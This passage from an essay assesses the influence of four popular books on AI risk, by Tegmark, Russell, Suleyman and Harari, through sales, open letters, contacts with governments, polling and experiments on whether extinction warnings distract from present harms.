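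His explanation also understates the role of decisions. The Irish Times (2025) traces the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 191 signatories, to a resolution that Ireland put to the United Nations in 1959. Ireland, which had no bomb and little power, asked the nuclear powers not to share the technology with countries that lacked it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen or more countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s, and today nine do. Several countries that could have built them chose not to, and South Africa built six and then dismantled them. Uranium and cost made that restraint easier, but governments still had to agree to it.

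The success is partial, as Suleyman says. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. The treaty also depends on inspectors who can weigh uranium and plutonium. A similar agreement on AI could count chips and data centres, but inspectors could not find every copy of a model that people had already downloaded.

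## What the books changed among readers, campaigners and governments

It is hard to show what a popular book changed. Sales and prizes show that people noticed it, and the author's later campaigns show what the author wanted. But a reader who grew worried about AI in 2023 may have been influenced by a book, a newspaper or using ChatGPT.

### Prizes and famous readers

*Life 3.0* spent two weeks on the New York Times hardcover non-fiction bestseller list in 2017 and appeared on the paper's business list that September and October. The Financial Times longlisted *Human Compatible* for its business book award in 2019 and shortlisted *The Coming Wave* in 2023, but neither won.

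Reliable sales figures are harder to find, because publishers seldom release them for a single title. Harari's publisher gives only a total for all his books, with no separate figure for *Nexus*.

Elon Musk called *Life 3.0* "worth reading" within a week of publication, and Barack Obama listed it among his favourite books of 2018. Bill Gates later called *The Coming Wave* his favourite book on AI. These recommendations probably sold copies, but Musk and Gates took the risk seriously before they read the books. Musk had already funded Tegmark's institute, and Gates signed a public warning about extinction three months before Suleyman's book came out. Obama is a better example of a reader from outside this field, but he had left the White House seven months before *Life 3.0* appeared.

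### Three public appeals

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, asking all AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. Tegmark, Russell and Harari signed. Suleyman is not among the prominent signatories listed in the institute's copy from that May, which counted 27,565 signatures. Pranksters had added some false names before the launch, but the institute said it had improved its checks and that the names at the top of the list were genuine.

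The companies ignored the letter. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* notes that more than 33,000 people eventually signed it, and that OpenAI later released GPT-4o and GPT-5.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Tegmark, Russell and Suleyman signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Harari is not among the hundreds of names the center displays first. The statement included no specific commitments, so chief executives could sign it and continue building the same models.

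The third appeal went much further. On 22 October 2025, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute launched a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Russell and Harari signed. Suleyman didn't, although Euronews (2025) quoted him as saying that "we shouldn't be inventing" superintelligence until it is proven safe. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

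| Appeal | Request | Tegmark | Russell | Suleyman | Harari |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause training for six months | Signed | Signed | Not among the prominent names | Signed |
| May 2023 | Treat extinction as a global priority | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not among the names displayed first |
| October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and wanted | His institute launched it | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |

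Tegmark promoted the third appeal by claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports the poll behind this claim, in which only 5 per cent of Americans supported the present unregulated development. Tegmark seems to have counted everyone else as an opponent of the race, which exaggerates the result. Asked more directly about superintelligence, a smaller but still large majority of 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

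### Whether to stop building superintelligence

Tegmark and Russell now campaign for the kind of ban that both doubted would work when they wrote their books. In a comment accompanying his signature, Russell said the 2025 statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures first. Governments already treat new medicines this way, but a regulator decides when a medicine is safe. The statement doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus or who would stop a country that went ahead without one.

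Suleyman has been more consistent with his book, which argues that countries can't simply stop. Fifteen days after the statement came out, he used his essay on humanist superintelligence to announce the Microsoft team that would build it. He admitted in the same essay that nobody he had met, in companies or in government, had "a reassuring answer" to how people could contain a machine designed to keep getting cleverer than they are. Every laboratory in the world would also have to contain it for ever.

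Suleyman wants to keep AI systems specialised. He cites a Microsoft medical program that solved 85 per cent of a set of very hard diagnostic cases, while human doctors managed about 20 per cent at best. The 2025 statement defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, so a program that only diagnoses patients would be legal under the prohibition. Harari, who signed, also wants controllable tools that help people now and calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary". The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether companies can be trusted to stop at specialised systems. Harari's position is more convincing, because Suleyman himself describes a market in which less safe systems may develop faster, and a company that restrains itself in such a market will be under constant pressure to abandon that restraint.

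Harari's and Suleyman's warnings have become about equally alarming. InternetUA's *Харарі оцінив шанси людства зберегти контроль над ШІ* (2026) reports that in August Harari told The Economist it was quite likely, on present trends, that AI would surpass people within ten years and take control. He denied that this was inevitable, and complained that company bosses who say it is are excusing themselves from responsibility. The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026) quotes him telling an audience in October that fascism was not the worst case because "fascism is still human". Euronews' *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns* (2026) reports that Suleyman attacked Anthropic for treating its AI like an ethical human being, which he thinks risks creating technology that nobody can control.

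### What reached governments

The pause letter says that extensive research has shown AI to pose profound risks, and cites twelve works in a footnote, including *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible*. This is weak evidence that the books had influence, because Tegmark's own institute wrote the letter.

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 spread further than any of the four books. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it aloud to the European Parliament that September. *Big bang, low bar* notes that the question of extinction also came up in the White House and 10 Downing Street that year, before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November. Three of the four authors had signed the statement, along with hundreds of other people, many of them more powerful.

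The authors also dealt with governments directly. Russell gave evidence to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. That month Suleyman's company, Inflection, joined the voluntary safety commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies, as *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman's position on AI* records. Russell would probably have been invited for his textbook and research alone, and *The Coming Wave* was not yet out when Inflection made its commitments.

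A request to the US Congress in June 2026 was close to an argument in The Coming Wave. According to InternetUA, Suleyman and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among those who asked for tighter controls on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, to stop people from using AI to help make a dangerous germ. Suleyman had warned about cheap DNA machines in the book three years earlier. But the other three run companies that test their own models for this danger, so they had reasons to sign whether or not they had read it.

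Polling suggests that the four books did not cause the jump in Americans' concern about AI. The Pew Research Center asked Americans whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. In 2021, 37 per cent were more concerned than excited, and in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38 per cent were. By early August 2023 the figure was 52 per cent. *Life 3.0* and *Human Compatible* had already been on sale for years while the figure barely changed, and *The Coming Wave* and *Nexus* had not yet come out when it jumped.

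So the rise almost certainly came from ChatGPT and the news coverage of it and the two open letters. The older books may have had an indirect effect, since they gave journalists and campaigners ready-made examples when the public suddenly wanted to know what could go wrong, but this would be very hard to measure. Concern about AI also extends beyond extinction. The survey research summarised in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* finds that Americans worry about lost jobs as well as existential threats, and that many people choose "equally concerned and excited" when a survey offers that option.

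### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Critics of the pause letter objected that it drew attention to the wrong dangers. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose paper on the risks of language models the letter cites, replied within days that it ignored the harm companies were already doing. In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the same point about books, saying that Tegmark and Bostrom tell "wonderful stories", which makes the risks they describe easy to discuss but doesn't show that those risks are the greatest.

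*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the objection into several claims about cause and effect. Critics say that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, gives technology executives a larger part in the debate, and lets companies steer discussion towards the future. Each claim needs evidence that the warnings caused the effect and that the effect drew attention away from present harms. Investors, for example, had many other reasons to put money into AI after ChatGPT. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current problems.

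Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings change what people worry about. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with a total of 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening lines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

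Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be. The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

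| Rating of present harms | First test | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If extinction headlines distracted people from present harms, these numbers should be negative, and only one is. That fall, of 0.42 in the second experiment, just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. It didn't recur in the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. A calculation from the published figures shows that the third experiment's results are consistent with a fall of at most about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. People in all groups thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

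This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or lost jobs. But the participants read five short items and answered straight away, so the result doesn't show the effect of months of coverage, or of a whole book on someone who chose to read it. All four of these books also discuss present harms alongside the larger ones, so their readers learn about both.

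The experiments also can't show whether warnings about extinction distract legislators from other harms. A survey participant can rate both kinds of harm as serious, but a parliamentary committee that spends weeks on extinction has less time for biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effect on political agendas, funding and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

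In a later study, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, concluded that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action. They argued that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to picture themselves in the story. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, talk of extinction is too weak to displace much public concern about other issues, and campaigners have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

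Tegmark's institute has moved in that direction. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules. In March Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on protecting families from dangerous AI companion apps, through training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. An organisation known for warning about extinction had brought a state government's attention to a present harm. One case can't show how often this happens, but researchers could find out by comparing what committees, regulators and grant-makers spent their time and money on before and after 2023.
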